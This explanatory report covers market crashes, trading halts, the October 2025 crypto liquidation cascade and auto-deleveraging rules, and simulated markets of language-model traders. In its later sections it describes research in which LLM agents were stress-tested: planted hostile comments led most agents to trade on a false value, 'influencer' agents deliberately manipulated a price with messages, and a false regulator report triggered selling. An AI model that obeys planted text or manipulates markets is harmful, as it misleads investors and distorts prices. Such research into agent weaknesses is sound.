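Automated market makers are harder to judge because they are useful between crises. The best-known evidence of this comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which began publishing updated quotes automatically in 2003. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, so the economists Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld could compare shares that had it with those that did not yet. Faster quotes attracted more algorithmic trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for large companies. The staggered start makes it unlikely that some other change in the market produced the result.

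The agencies' 2015 report describes similar conditions in government bonds. Gaps between buying and selling prices were very narrow by historical standards, and automated firms supplied most of the depth near the best prices. FIA PTG, a group that represents such firms, emphasised that finding in its response. The report also discusses whether better average liquidity comes with a greater risk of rare, severe disruptions, but it reaches no conclusion, and two episodes are too few to settle the question.

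Some high-frequency trading also hurts other market makers. In the E-mini data from 3 to 5 May 2010, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the purchases that accepted someone else's offer. They made 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts sold before the price rose, and 15% among the first 100 at the new price. Kirilenko and colleagues see this as consistent with fast firms buying from slower ones that have not yet updated their prices. A market maker who expects to lose money this way must charge everyone a little more or offer fewer contracts.

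### Limits on price moves since 2010

In May 2010 the United States already had a rule for halting its whole stock market, but Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that the day's 9.16% fall was too small to trigger it. The SEC was by then working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. From that June, a share that moved 10% within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes before the end of the year.

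These early pauses began only after a trade had taken place at an extreme price, so a single mistaken order could stop trading in a healthy company. Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced them from 2013, prevents trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones.

If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, nobody may trade below $38 or above $42. If sellers lower their offers to $38 and buyers will not pay that much, the share enters a limit state, in which trading can continue at $38 if a buyer appears. If the offers at that price are still waiting after 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and normally restarts with an auction. The rule applies to every exchange, so orders cannot move to an unrestricted venue as they did with Accenture.

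Its first major test came on the morning of 24 August 2015, when shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a portfolio of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its portfolio. With many funds halted, some repeatedly, and many shares slow to open, they could not easily do this, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The limits prevented trades at a penny but also obstructed the arbitrageurs who would have corrected the prices. The exchanges later changed how they restart trading after a halt.

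Regulators also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. In March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread, the index fell that far on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On one of those days, 16 March, the index still closed 12% lower. A pause can give buyers time to return when prices have fallen for no clear reason, but it cannot reverse a fall that reflects bad news.

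These cases do not show what would have happened without the halts, which is one reason researchers also test halts in simulated markets. Halts can also fail for reasons unrelated to traders. On 3 June 2024, a software fault in the system that publishes the price bands led to halts in about 40 securities. Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each traded at $185.10 before the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in them and cancelled the trades.

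## October 2025: automatic liquidations in crypto markets

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions, the largest one-day total on record according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Software closed losing positions once their collateral ran low. When losses grew too large, it also closed profitable positions. The exchange Hyperliquid records its trades on a public blockchain, so outside researchers can follow its forced sales minute by minute.

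### How an exchange closes a position

The contracts at the centre of the crash were perpetual futures, which track the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader who buys one (goes long) gains when the price rises, and a trader who sells one (goes short) gains when it falls. If the contract trades above the price of the currency, longs pay shorts a regular fee, and if it trades below, shorts pay longs, which keeps the two prices close. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) puts the maximum leverage on exchanges that offer these contracts at 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago.

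Suppose Ana deposits $1,000 and buys 100 contracts at $100 each. Her position is worth $10,000, so her leverage is 10, and she would lose her whole deposit if the price fell to $90. Below that price, she would owe the winning traders money she does not have. The exchange therefore sets a maintenance margin, the least equity she must keep. If that minimum is $100, the exchange's liquidation engine, the program that closes failing positions, starts selling her contracts when the price falls to $91.

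If the engine sells at $90.50, the exchange may add the remaining $50 to an insurance fund. If the price drops so fast that the engine can sell only at $88, Ana has lost $1,200 and the fund must cover the $200 shortfall.

When the fund runs out, the exchange forcibly closes profitable traders' positions, a process called auto-deleveraging. Ben went short 100 contracts at $100, so at $88 he has a paper profit of $1,200. The exchange closes his position against Ana's at $90, the price at which her deposit exactly covers her loss. Ben receives $1,000, and the $200 he gives up covers the rest of Ana's loss at $88. If the price then falls to $80, he misses another $800 in profit. If it recovers to $96, he is better off, because keeping the position would have earned him only $400.

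Traditional futures exchanges rely on default funds that member firms pay into, and they can settle disputes in court afterwards. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* that crypto exchanges need a formula that allocates losses immediately, because their customers are pseudonymous and can withdraw at any hour. If an exchange waited, customers would rush to take their money out first. Leaving the decision to an exchange's discretion can also cause problems. During a price spike in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading and cancelled trades, which led to lawsuits and damaged confidence in the exchange.

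### Prices and market makers on 10 October

Traders had borrowed heavily in 2025. Sandmark's *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* (2025) reports that the value of outstanding Bitcoin contracts had risen 44% since January and the value of Ether contracts had more than doubled. On 10 October President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese imports, and at 20:50 UTC (4:50 p.m. in New York) he confirmed a tariff of 100%.

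Bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that Friday, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Smaller cryptocurrencies, or tokens, fell much further. The tokens in one large data set fell about 47% on average, according to CryptoNewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto*. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent. Binance said limit orders placed years earlier had contributed to falls like this one, much as stub quotes had in 2010.

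According to MEXC's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure*, Binance later reported that automated risk controls had cut market makers' exposure as prices fell. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) uses order-book data to estimate the effective number of liquidity providers per token, which is low when a few firms supply most of the orders. The average fell from 8.7 at 18:00 to 2.8 at 21:00, when 73% of tokens had fewer than three. By midnight it had recovered to 6.9.

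Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, measured the gap between the best buying and selling prices for five major contracts on Hyperliquid. In the hour from 21:00, the median gap was more than 25 times its normal size. Within about three weeks it was close to normal, but the amounts on offer at the best prices were still 10% to 23% below their earlier levels. As in the Treasury market in 2014, anyone looking only at the best prices would have overestimated how much the market could absorb.

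Spreading money across tokens gave little protection. Garcia Seuma (2026) studied seven crypto crashes, including this one, in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, using 22 to 30 contracts on Binance. In six of the crashes, the average correlation between contracts jumped to about 0.85 to 0.90 at the onset. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, 30 contracts with that correlation diversify a portfolio about as well as 1.1 or 1.2 uncorrelated ones.

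### What the $19 billion counts

The $19 billion is the size of the positions that exchanges closed, not the amount traders lost. At 10x leverage, traders would lose about $1 billion of collateral if exchanges closed $10 billion of their positions.

Estimates of the total also differ widely. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* attributes more than $10 billion to Hyperliquid and only about $2.4 billion to Binance. Chitra and colleagues count $2.1 billion in Hyperliquid's public record between 21:16 and 21:27, the period of repeated auto-deleveraging. Their window is much shorter than CryptoSlate's, which probably explains part of the gap.

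Double counting may explain some of the rest. Hyperliquid's log marks both sides of a forced trade as a liquidation, so anyone who adds up every marked entry counts each trade twice. An earlier paper by Garcia Seuma, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), notes that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so outsiders cannot check its total. Hyperliquid's large share may therefore partly reflect its better public records.

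### Collateral that lost its price on one exchange

Binance let traders use other tokens as collateral. One was USDe, which its issuer, Ethena, designed to stay at $1. Two others, WBETH and BNSOL, represented Ether and Solana that their owners had locked up to earn a return. All three fell sharply on Binance, and USDe traded below $0.66, according to The Block.

A trader with a $50,000 position and 10,000 USDe as collateral has leverage of 5 when USDe trades at $1. If USDe drops to $0.66, the collateral shrinks to $6,600 and leverage rises to 7.6, even if the position itself has lost nothing. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that pooling collateral in this way exposes a whole portfolio to losses in its weakest asset.

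Blockworks' *Attack on Binance?* points out that Binance valued these tokens at prices from its own thinly traded markets, while Ethena was still redeeming USDe for $1. An arbitrageur who bought USDe at 66 cents and redeemed it would have made 34 cents per token. But Binance reported congested blockchains and soaring transaction fees, and FTI Consulting mentions that frozen exchange interfaces kept some traders from moving money between exchanges. Although the error was obvious, too few traders could reach both markets in time to correct it.

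Some critics blamed these collateral prices for the whole crash. Binance denied this in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, though it admitted that some of the platform's modules failed briefly after 21:18. The timing supports Binance's position that the prices did not start the crash. Forced selling on Hyperliquid peaked at 21:19, before the period for which Binance compensated holders of the three tokens, which began at 21:36. Binance later said that about 75% of liquidations came before its price indexes went wrong, according to CryptoNewz (2026). The bad prices may still have caused some of the remaining 25%.

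Binance paid users about $283 million in compensation within two days, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), and later offered more. CoinGlass' *Binance to compensate some users after several markets depeg* reports that co-founder Yi He ruled out compensation for unrealised profits and for losses from market movements. A trader in Ben's position would therefore probably have received nothing.

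### Forced selling on Hyperliquid

Garcia Seuma used Hyperliquid's log to measure how strongly forced sales triggered more forced sales. About 88% of the forced selling after 20:50 happened within 30 minutes. In the worst minute, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions, but only $64 million reached the order book. The rest went to Hyperliquid's backstop, a pool of investors' money that takes over positions the market cannot absorb. Over the whole episode, the backstop took 63% of the total.

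The paper's branching ratio is the loop gain of the cascade model. It was about 0.03 the day before, reached 0.20 in the half hour after 20:50, and then declined. Each $100 of forced sales on Hyperliquid led to at most about $20 of further forced sales there, far too little to keep a cascade going. Garcia Seuma concludes that the initial shock, the number of positions in its path and the loss of liquidity determined the damage.

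This is good evidence that a backstop can dampen a cascade, because positions that never reach the order book do not push the price down. The cascade across the whole market could still have been stronger, because a forced sale on Binance also lowers the price on Hyperliquid, and the measurement leaves out sales that spread between exchanges. If five exchanges like Hyperliquid shared one price, and a sale on any of them moved it equally, their combined loop gain would be almost 1. Garcia Seuma expects exchanges without such a backstop to have a higher gain, but this is hard to check because Binance's records are missing.

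### How auto-deleveraging breaks a hedge

Ben's short position was a bet on a falling price, but many traders go short to protect something they own. Suppose a trader with $100,000 of equity is long $1 million of one token and short $1 million of a similar one, on an exchange that pools collateral across positions. If both tokens fall by 20%, the trader loses $200,000 on the first and gains $200,000 on the second, so the equity does not change.

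The exchange now closes the short through auto-deleveraging. This leaves the trader with an $800,000 long position and $100,000 of equity, a leverage of 8. Another 12.5% fall in the first token would wipe out the account, whereas before the closure the trader would have lost nothing if both tokens had kept falling together. To become neutral again, the trader must sell $800,000 of the first token in a market with few buyers or find someone to take the other side of a new short. If the trader does neither and the price keeps falling, the liquidation engine will sell the position anyway.

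Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's account of the crash, warns of this sequence. The risk is greatest after a large fall, because exchanges usually rank positions with large profits higher for closure, and the short side of a hedge then has a large profit. The risk also gives market makers, who often hedge what they buy, another reason to leave the market early. The number of hedges broken on 10 October is unknown because Hyperliquid's log does not include offsetting positions that traders held on other exchanges.

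### The dispute over whose positions to close

Most exchanges rank winning positions by percentage profit multiplied by leverage, then close each position completely before moving to the next, starting with the highest-ranked. BitMEX, an early crypto exchange, introduced this formula, and Chitra estimates that exchanges handling well over 95% of perpetual futures trading use it. Exchanges could instead reduce every position by the same percentage (pro rata), or reduce positions only in the accounts with the highest leverage until their leverage falls to a common ceiling (water-filling).

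The table shows how the three rules would remove $600 of positions from three accounts, each with $100 of equity.

| Account | Position | Leverage | Profit | Ranking score | Queue removes | Pro rata removes | Water-filling removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | $0 | $353 | $550 |
| B | $500 | 5 | 8% | 0.40 | $400 | $176 | $50 |
| C | $200 | 2 | 25% | 0.50 | $200 | $71 | $0 |

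The queue closes the safest account completely and leaves the riskiest one untouched. Water-filling reduces A and B to a leverage of 4.5. Pro rata allocation spreads the burden evenly but leaves A with a leverage of about 6.5.

After the crash, traders complained that Hyperliquid had closed positions with leverage as low as 1.2x. Doug Colkitt, a crypto exchange developer, told Blockworks that if prices move far enough, an exchange eventually needs "a way to shut down the entire casino".

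In a December 2025 paper, Chitra estimated that Hyperliquid's rule had cost winning traders about $653 million more than necessary. Dan Robinson, a crypto researcher, objected that the paper misrepresented the process, because Hyperliquid closes contracts rather than taking a share of a trader's whole account (Thogiti, 2025, *Autodeleveraging, Hyperliquid, and the $653m Debate*). Chitra revised the paper to count only lost profits, which reduced the estimate to between $45.0 million and $51.7 million. That is still roughly half of the losing traders' combined shortfall of about $100 million.

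Jeff Yan, a co-founder of Hyperliquid, replied to Chitra's post, "Those who can, do. Those who can’t, fud" (slang for spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. He also claimed that auto-deleveraging had made users hundreds of millions of dollars overall, according to MEXC. Independent work supports the direction of that claim. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the public record that found the closed shorts had been profitable in hindsight, because the exchange closed them near the lowest prices.

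Chitra compared the profits Hyperliquid removed with the amount needed to cover the shortfall, while Yan's claim depends on the later recovery in prices. A rule that closes shorts near the bottom can therefore look good by Yan's measure and wasteful by Chitra's. Neither measure includes the harm to a trader who wanted the short as protection.

Chitra also argues that no rule can fully protect an exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders all at once. In *ADL Trilemma, Assumption J.3, and Dan Robinson’s Critique and Tarun's Paper Fixes*, Thogiti (2025) argues that these goals conflict only when expected shortfalls exceed what the exchange can pay from its fees, so lower leverage could avoid the conflict.

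Campbell and colleagues favour water-filling because, when an exchange handles each token separately, this rule leaves it with the least risk of further shortfalls. For accounts that hold several tokens, they adjust leverage for offsetting positions, so the exchange reduces well-hedged portfolios less. They found that Hyperliquid had tended to close accounts fully, with little regard to leverage. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) proposes a range of rules between pro rata and water-filling. When the paper replayed the episode in 18 markets, several of these rules treated traders more equally than Hyperliquid had and left less risk. Such replays typically hold the path of prices fixed, so they cannot show whether a better rule would have kept market makers in the market or reduced the selling.

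### A market without a common halt or a lender

Crypto traders had nothing like the New York Fed's intervention over LTCM in 1998 or the five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010. Hyperliquid has no circuit breakers, no halt covered all the exchanges, and no central bank was ready to buy. A halt on only one exchange might have made things worse, because that exchange could not have closed losing positions while prices kept falling elsewhere.

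Even so, the market did not collapse. Jenna Wright, an executive at the trading-platform operator LMAX Group, argues in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age* that it broadly passed a real-time stress test and avoided a breakdown like that of 2022. Hyperliquid's backstop supports her view, since it absorbed failing positions much as JPMorgan and Citadel took over Amaranth's. But the exchanges also stayed solvent by closing winning positions, some of which may have been hedges, so part of their stability came at the expense of traders who had managed their risk well.

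Similar closures happened again in late July 2026, when a contract on Hyperliquid that tracks shares in the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix moved abnormally. Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* reports that the exchange liquidated $59 million of positions within minutes. The contract trades around the clock, while the shares trade only during sessions in Seoul. Sandmark's *Hyperliquid Market Operator To Reimburse SK Hynix Perp Liquidation Losses* reports that 100 accounts on the winning side also lost their positions. People intervened only after the automatic liquidations were over, when the company that runs that market promised to cover losses from the abnormal part of the move.

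Liquidation engines are not AI agents. *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, a study by the security firm OtterSec, found that Hyperliquid's engine runs a fixed set of checks at the end of each block, the batch in which the blockchain records transactions. It does not forecast prices, learn from experience or account for the effect of its sales on anyone else. The October crash is therefore weak evidence of how AI traders would choose to behave under stress, but it does show that their choices might matter little once they have borrowed. An AI that correctly judged a token to be underpriced and chose to hold it would still lose its position at the same price as any other trader with the same collateral.

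## Simulated markets of language-model traders with shared information

An LLM trader is an agent that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to make trading decisions. Unlike a liquidation engine, it reads news and instructions in ordinary language and can weigh them differently each time. Researchers have filled simulated markets with these agents to see how they affect prices. Nobody borrows in the market experiments described here, so no lender can force a sale and prices respond only to the agents' choices.

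In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examine whether more capable models make a market safer. The team, which includes Andrew Lo, who also co-wrote the studies of August 2007, first measured how similar different models' trades are, then ran simulated markets in which many agents act on the same information.

### Corrections and remainders

Traders who all buy an underpriced share are acting alike, but they are also correcting the price. Ross and colleagues therefore split each order into two parts:

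order = λ × (value − price) + remainder

Here λ is the number of shares an agent typically buys per dollar of underpricing, estimated by fitting a straight line to its orders. With a λ of 1.25, a value of $120 and a price of $100, the line predicts a purchase of 25 shares. An agent that buys 30 has a remainder of 5. A remainder may reflect a recent price trend, an analyst's opinion, a limit on the agent's cash or a mistake.

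Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between value and price, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Because the remainders were correlated, averaging them across more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only as much as averaging about 2.1 independent agents.

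The correlation was higher among more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability in two ways, with a test of knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They then predicted each pair's correlation from the two models' average capability and whether the same company had made both. These two factors explained 58.0% of the variation between pairs using MMLU-Pro and 47.5% using the Arena ratings. In both cases, only capability was a significant predictor.

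### How far the panel result can be trusted

The 21 pairs come from seven models, so each model appears in six pairs. One unusual model can therefore shift six data points, which makes the result less certain than its p-values suggest. The capability scores are also uncertain. Among the eight models listed in the paper, GPT-5.4 nano ranks second from bottom on MMLU-Pro but third from top in the Arena ratings.

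Models' remainders can be correlated even when the models share no error. For example, two models facing the same gap might both buy 30 shares when analysts are positive and 20 when they are negative. Their remainders would match perfectly, even if both models were right to consider the analysts' views. A weaker model that overlooked those views would match neither. Capable models' remainders may therefore correlate more because these models read the scenarios more carefully. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that remainders can contain sensible reasoning. Adding trend, volatility and analysts' views to the fitted line would show how much of the correlation those factors leave unexplained.

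Weaker models may also answer less consistently, and random variation in a model's answers lowers its measured correlation with every other model. Averaging five answers reduces this effect but does not remove it. The lower correlation would still improve prices, but it would not mean that weaker models reason more independently.

The finding about companies is weaker still. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven can contain only three same-company pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used far more data: answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models in one set and 71 in another. In the smaller set, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more, as Ross and colleagues would expect. But in both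 sets, models from the same company also agreed more than others. In a third set, of only 20 models, Kim and colleagues could not distinguish the company effect from zero either. Using several providers therefore probably helps somewhat, though less than the number of providers suggests.

The panel could also understate agreement, because the fitted line includes a constant that absorbs any bias a model shows in every scenario. If all seven models always bought ten shares too many, their remainders would not include that shared error.

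Language models show a shared bias of this kind when they recommend real stocks. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a market fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

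Models that make the same call are right or wrong together, so unanimity almost guarantees a high correlation, which does not show that the models reasoned alike. The sample also leaves out days when a model's call was Hold, and 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls were Sell. Even so, anyone who bought whenever all three models agreed would have gained little from consulting models from three companies.

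### Prices when the signal is sound

In their first simulation, Ross and colleagues put LLM traders in a market for a single asset. Its true value begins at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through 100 rounds and drops to $90 after two thirds. Each agent sees the price, its recent history, the agent's own cash and shares, and a noisy signal of the true value. Noise traders, who buy and sell at random, make up the rest of the market. A market maker keeps a fixed gap of 0.5% between its buying and selling prices and never withdraws. After each round, the price changes by:

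δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

The multiplier δ is larger when liquidity is scarce.

For all three model families, tracking error, the average distance between price and value, fell steadily as LLM traders replaced noise traders. The price rule explains why. With a δ of 0.2 and a λ of 1.25, a market of only LLM traders closes a quarter of the gap between price and value each round, so the price gets more than halfway to the new value within three rounds. If only a fifth of the traders are LLMs, the noise traders' orders cancel out on average, and the same correction takes 14 rounds.

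The most aggressive model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, tracked value best, with a λ of about 1.51 and a tracking error of $1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a λ of 1.15 and an error of $2.10, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell between them on both measures. Sonnet scores highest of the three on MMLU-Pro and Gemini lowest, so in this market how cautiously a model traded mattered more than its general ability.

Aggressive correction can overshoot. If δ were 1, agents with a λ of 1.51 would push the price past its value by about half the original gap. If λ × δ were above 2, each overshoot would be larger than the last, even though every agent knew the value. Each would be reacting to the gap without allowing for the others, much like Stein's momentum traders. Ross and colleagues mention that LLM participation increased instability at its peak.

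A market of noise traders, who know nothing about value, is also an easy standard to beat. Any program that bought when the price was below the signal and sold when it was above would improve prices. The simulation therefore shows that LLM traders can use a sound signal, but it does not test whether they catch one another's mistakes.

### Commentary that discredits the signal

In the second simulation, every agent also read eight market comments each round. In one version, the comments were generic and conflicting. In the other, all eight claimed the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower figure.

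With generic comments, the agents still tracked value better than noise traders did, and every order they placed moved the price towards value. With hostile comments, tracking error rose with the share of LLM traders. In markets made up entirely of LLM traders, it was five to seven times as high as in markets with only noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

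The same price rule explains the harm, because agreement moves the price faster towards whatever the agents believe. When the value jumps to $120 and the price is still $100, an agent that trusts the signal sees $20 of underpricing and, with a λ of 1.25, buys 25 shares. An agent that takes 30% off the signal puts the value at $84, sees $16 of overpricing and sells 20 shares. With a δ of 0.2, the price rises by $5 in that round if all the agents trust the signal and falls by $4 if they are all misled.

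Disagreement among the agents would have reduced the pricing error. If half had ignored the commentary, the price would have settled at $102, midway between the two estimates, halving the error. If half had taken 30% off the signal and half had added 30%, their mistakes would have canceled and the price would have settled at $120. Neither happened because the hostile comments pushed every agent's estimate in the same direction.

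The agents could have scored near 50% on directional accuracy without guessing. Once the price had fallen to $84, agents who thought the asset was worth $84 would buy and sell in roughly equal numbers, and only their purchases would count as correct. But prices apparently fell further than that. A price that stayed 25% to 30% below value would be wrong by $26 to $31 on average, about three times the $10 average error of a price stuck at $100. The agents' error was five to seven times that of the noise traders, which suggests that the agents kept selling even below the commentary's estimate.

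The comments gave the agents both a conclusion and trading instructions, so the experiment partly tests obedience. The agents had no second source to check, and without a human comparison it is unclear whether people who read eight unanimous warnings would have done better. The paper also did not vary the number of hostile comments, so it cannot show how much one dissenting source would have helped.

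The simulation also does not connect the harm to the panel's finding about capability. The LLM traders in each market were copies of one model reading the same comments, so they would have erred together even if different companies' models had nothing in common. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest accuracy, which fits the paper's title, but three models with three runs of each condition are too few to establish a trend.

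### Different roles for one model

Agents built on the same model can trade differently. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated markets of eight GPT-4o agents with different instructions, using roles such as market maker, speculator and optimist. The asset they traded paid an average dividend of $1.40 per round and cash earned 5%, so the asset's value was $1.40/0.05 = $28.

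The price rose towards $28 over 15 rounds when it began at $14, but stayed far too high when it began at $56. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents corrected underpricing better than overpricing, but the choice of roles may explain much of the difference. Two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic, and none were told to be pessimistic. The agents could sell the shares they owned but could not sell short.

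The agents followed their roles even when doing so lost money. Such a trader may keep a bad strategy even as rivals profit from it, so losses would have to drive the trader out of the market, as Friedman expected. The people who write the agents' instructions can therefore create variety among traders, or destroy it by all writing similar instructions.

Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models "might exhibit correlated responses to specific market conditions". The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) says Lopez-Lira's paper found that similar prompts produced correlated behaviour. The paper shows that instructions strongly affect trades, which makes such correlation likely, but it does not report how closely the trades of similarly instructed agents matched. The survey adds that none of the studies it reviewed had applied standard measures of herding to AI agents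 trading in live markets.

In a November 2025 presentation, Lopez-Lira described a run in which agents could post messages. Two influencers tried to manipulate the price, four followers were open to persuasion, two value investors made their own estimates, and one contrarian argued against the crowd. The influencers called the share cheap, the followers repeated the claim, and the price rose from $28 to $30.80. The value investors sold at the top. The influencers then called the share expensive, and the price fell back.

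The false message moved the price by just 10%, and only briefly, whereas the hostile commentary in the study by Ross and colleagues produced large and persistent errors. The value investors probably helped limit the move, because they had their own estimates and shares to sell. But the influencers also reversed their message, so we can't tell from this run whether the value investors would have corrected the price alone. The followers' instructions made them easy to sway, but Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models generally herd less than people do.

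### Markets with several model families

Ross and colleagues ran no market that mixed model families, but they analyze the question algebraically in an appendix. They divide each agent's remainder into parts shared within its model family, shared by every agent and unique to that agent. If these parts account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, the remainders of two agents correlate at 0.5 when the agents come from the same family and at 0.2 when they don't. With very many agents, the floor is 50% of a single agent's variance if all belong to one family and 27.5% if they are split equally among four. It never goes below 20%, however many families there are.

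In the simulation, the part shared by all agents came mainly from identical starting portfolios, which made the agents run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real firms start with different portfolios, so this source of similarity should be weaker in practice. But the algebra assumes that the tendencies a model family gets from training are unrelated to those of other families. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the panel, in which capable models from different companies acted alike.

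*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) extends this idea to AI systems that manage clients' investments. In its model, millions of clients are equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors because one company dominates the chatbot market. Spreading the clients evenly over very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5. Shared views mostly crowd clients into the same individual shares, while automatic selling rules cause the market-wide falls.

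Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, mixed model families, with five agents each from Llama, Qwen and Mistral, all small models that anyone can download. They changed only the wording of a company announcement. When they added explanatory text to a notice of layoffs, the Mistral agents went from trading at 14% of their opportunities to 75%. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, though they were still only a third of the agents. Across 30 runs, the agents went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to placing 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

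Diversity did limit the effect of wording in another case. When Li and Bandyopadhyay reworded an announcement about raising money, the mix of model families that traded changed sharply, but their responses offset one another, so sell orders exceeded buy orders by 29 with one wording and 26 with the other. In a later test with six new events, the researchers added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts. Net buying fell in every event, and the families' responses mostly reinforced one another. Different models can therefore offset one another's reactions, but a firm could not rely on this without testing the particular kind of news.

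Mixed markets can also behave differently from one run to the next. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran three markets with four agents from each of six older models. Prices stayed near value in two, and a bubble formed in the third. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found similar variation among 15 newer models. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents tended to produce them. The most advanced models kept prices near value in markets of their own kind but began to follow trends when they traded among trend-followers. Gemini 3 Flash earned more by following trends and made prices more volatile.

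That experiment gave them good reason to follow the trend. Six agents forecast the price, and the price depends on their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60. If five agents forecast 300 and one forecasts 60, the price is about 250. Agents earn nothing when their forecasts miss the price by more than 7, so the agent that forecast the asset's true value goes unrewarded, as Keynes would have expected. A real trader could bet against the bubble and wait, but might run out of money first, as MotherRock did.

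## Simulated crashes: selling rules, trading halts and model diversity

When agents all decide to sell, the market does not necessarily crash, because other traders may be able to buy what they sell. Two simulations test when that buying is not enough to prevent a crash. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, follow a few hundred LLM traders through a single hour. Kohli (2026) follows AI-managed investment accounts over several years.

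### How three models trade one position

Wang and Saxena first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model held 300 shares in a company and could buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the price change over the previous five minutes and whether the position was new or already losing 3%. In half the cases they added a false report that regulators were investigating the company.

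The three models reacted similarly to bad news but not to falling prices. After the false report, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time, and when they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought new dips but sold in up to a third of cases when its position was already losing money.

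### How quickly buyers can absorb the selling

Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with agents that bought and sold as often as the real models had. The asset is worth $100 throughout the hour, and each second its price changes by:

impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + a little random noise

Price impact starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when the price is volatile, to reflect how liquidity thinned in May 2010. Value traders, who know the asset is worth $100, counter a fall by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that.

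That buying rate explains most of the results. If someone steadily sells 200 shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy 200 a second, which happens $2.50 below value. In general:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

The formula closely matches two tests without any agents. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes (200 a second) lowered the price by 2.6%. Another, modelled on the 2010 crash, sold 220,000 shares over five minutes (733 a second) and lowered it by 9.2%.

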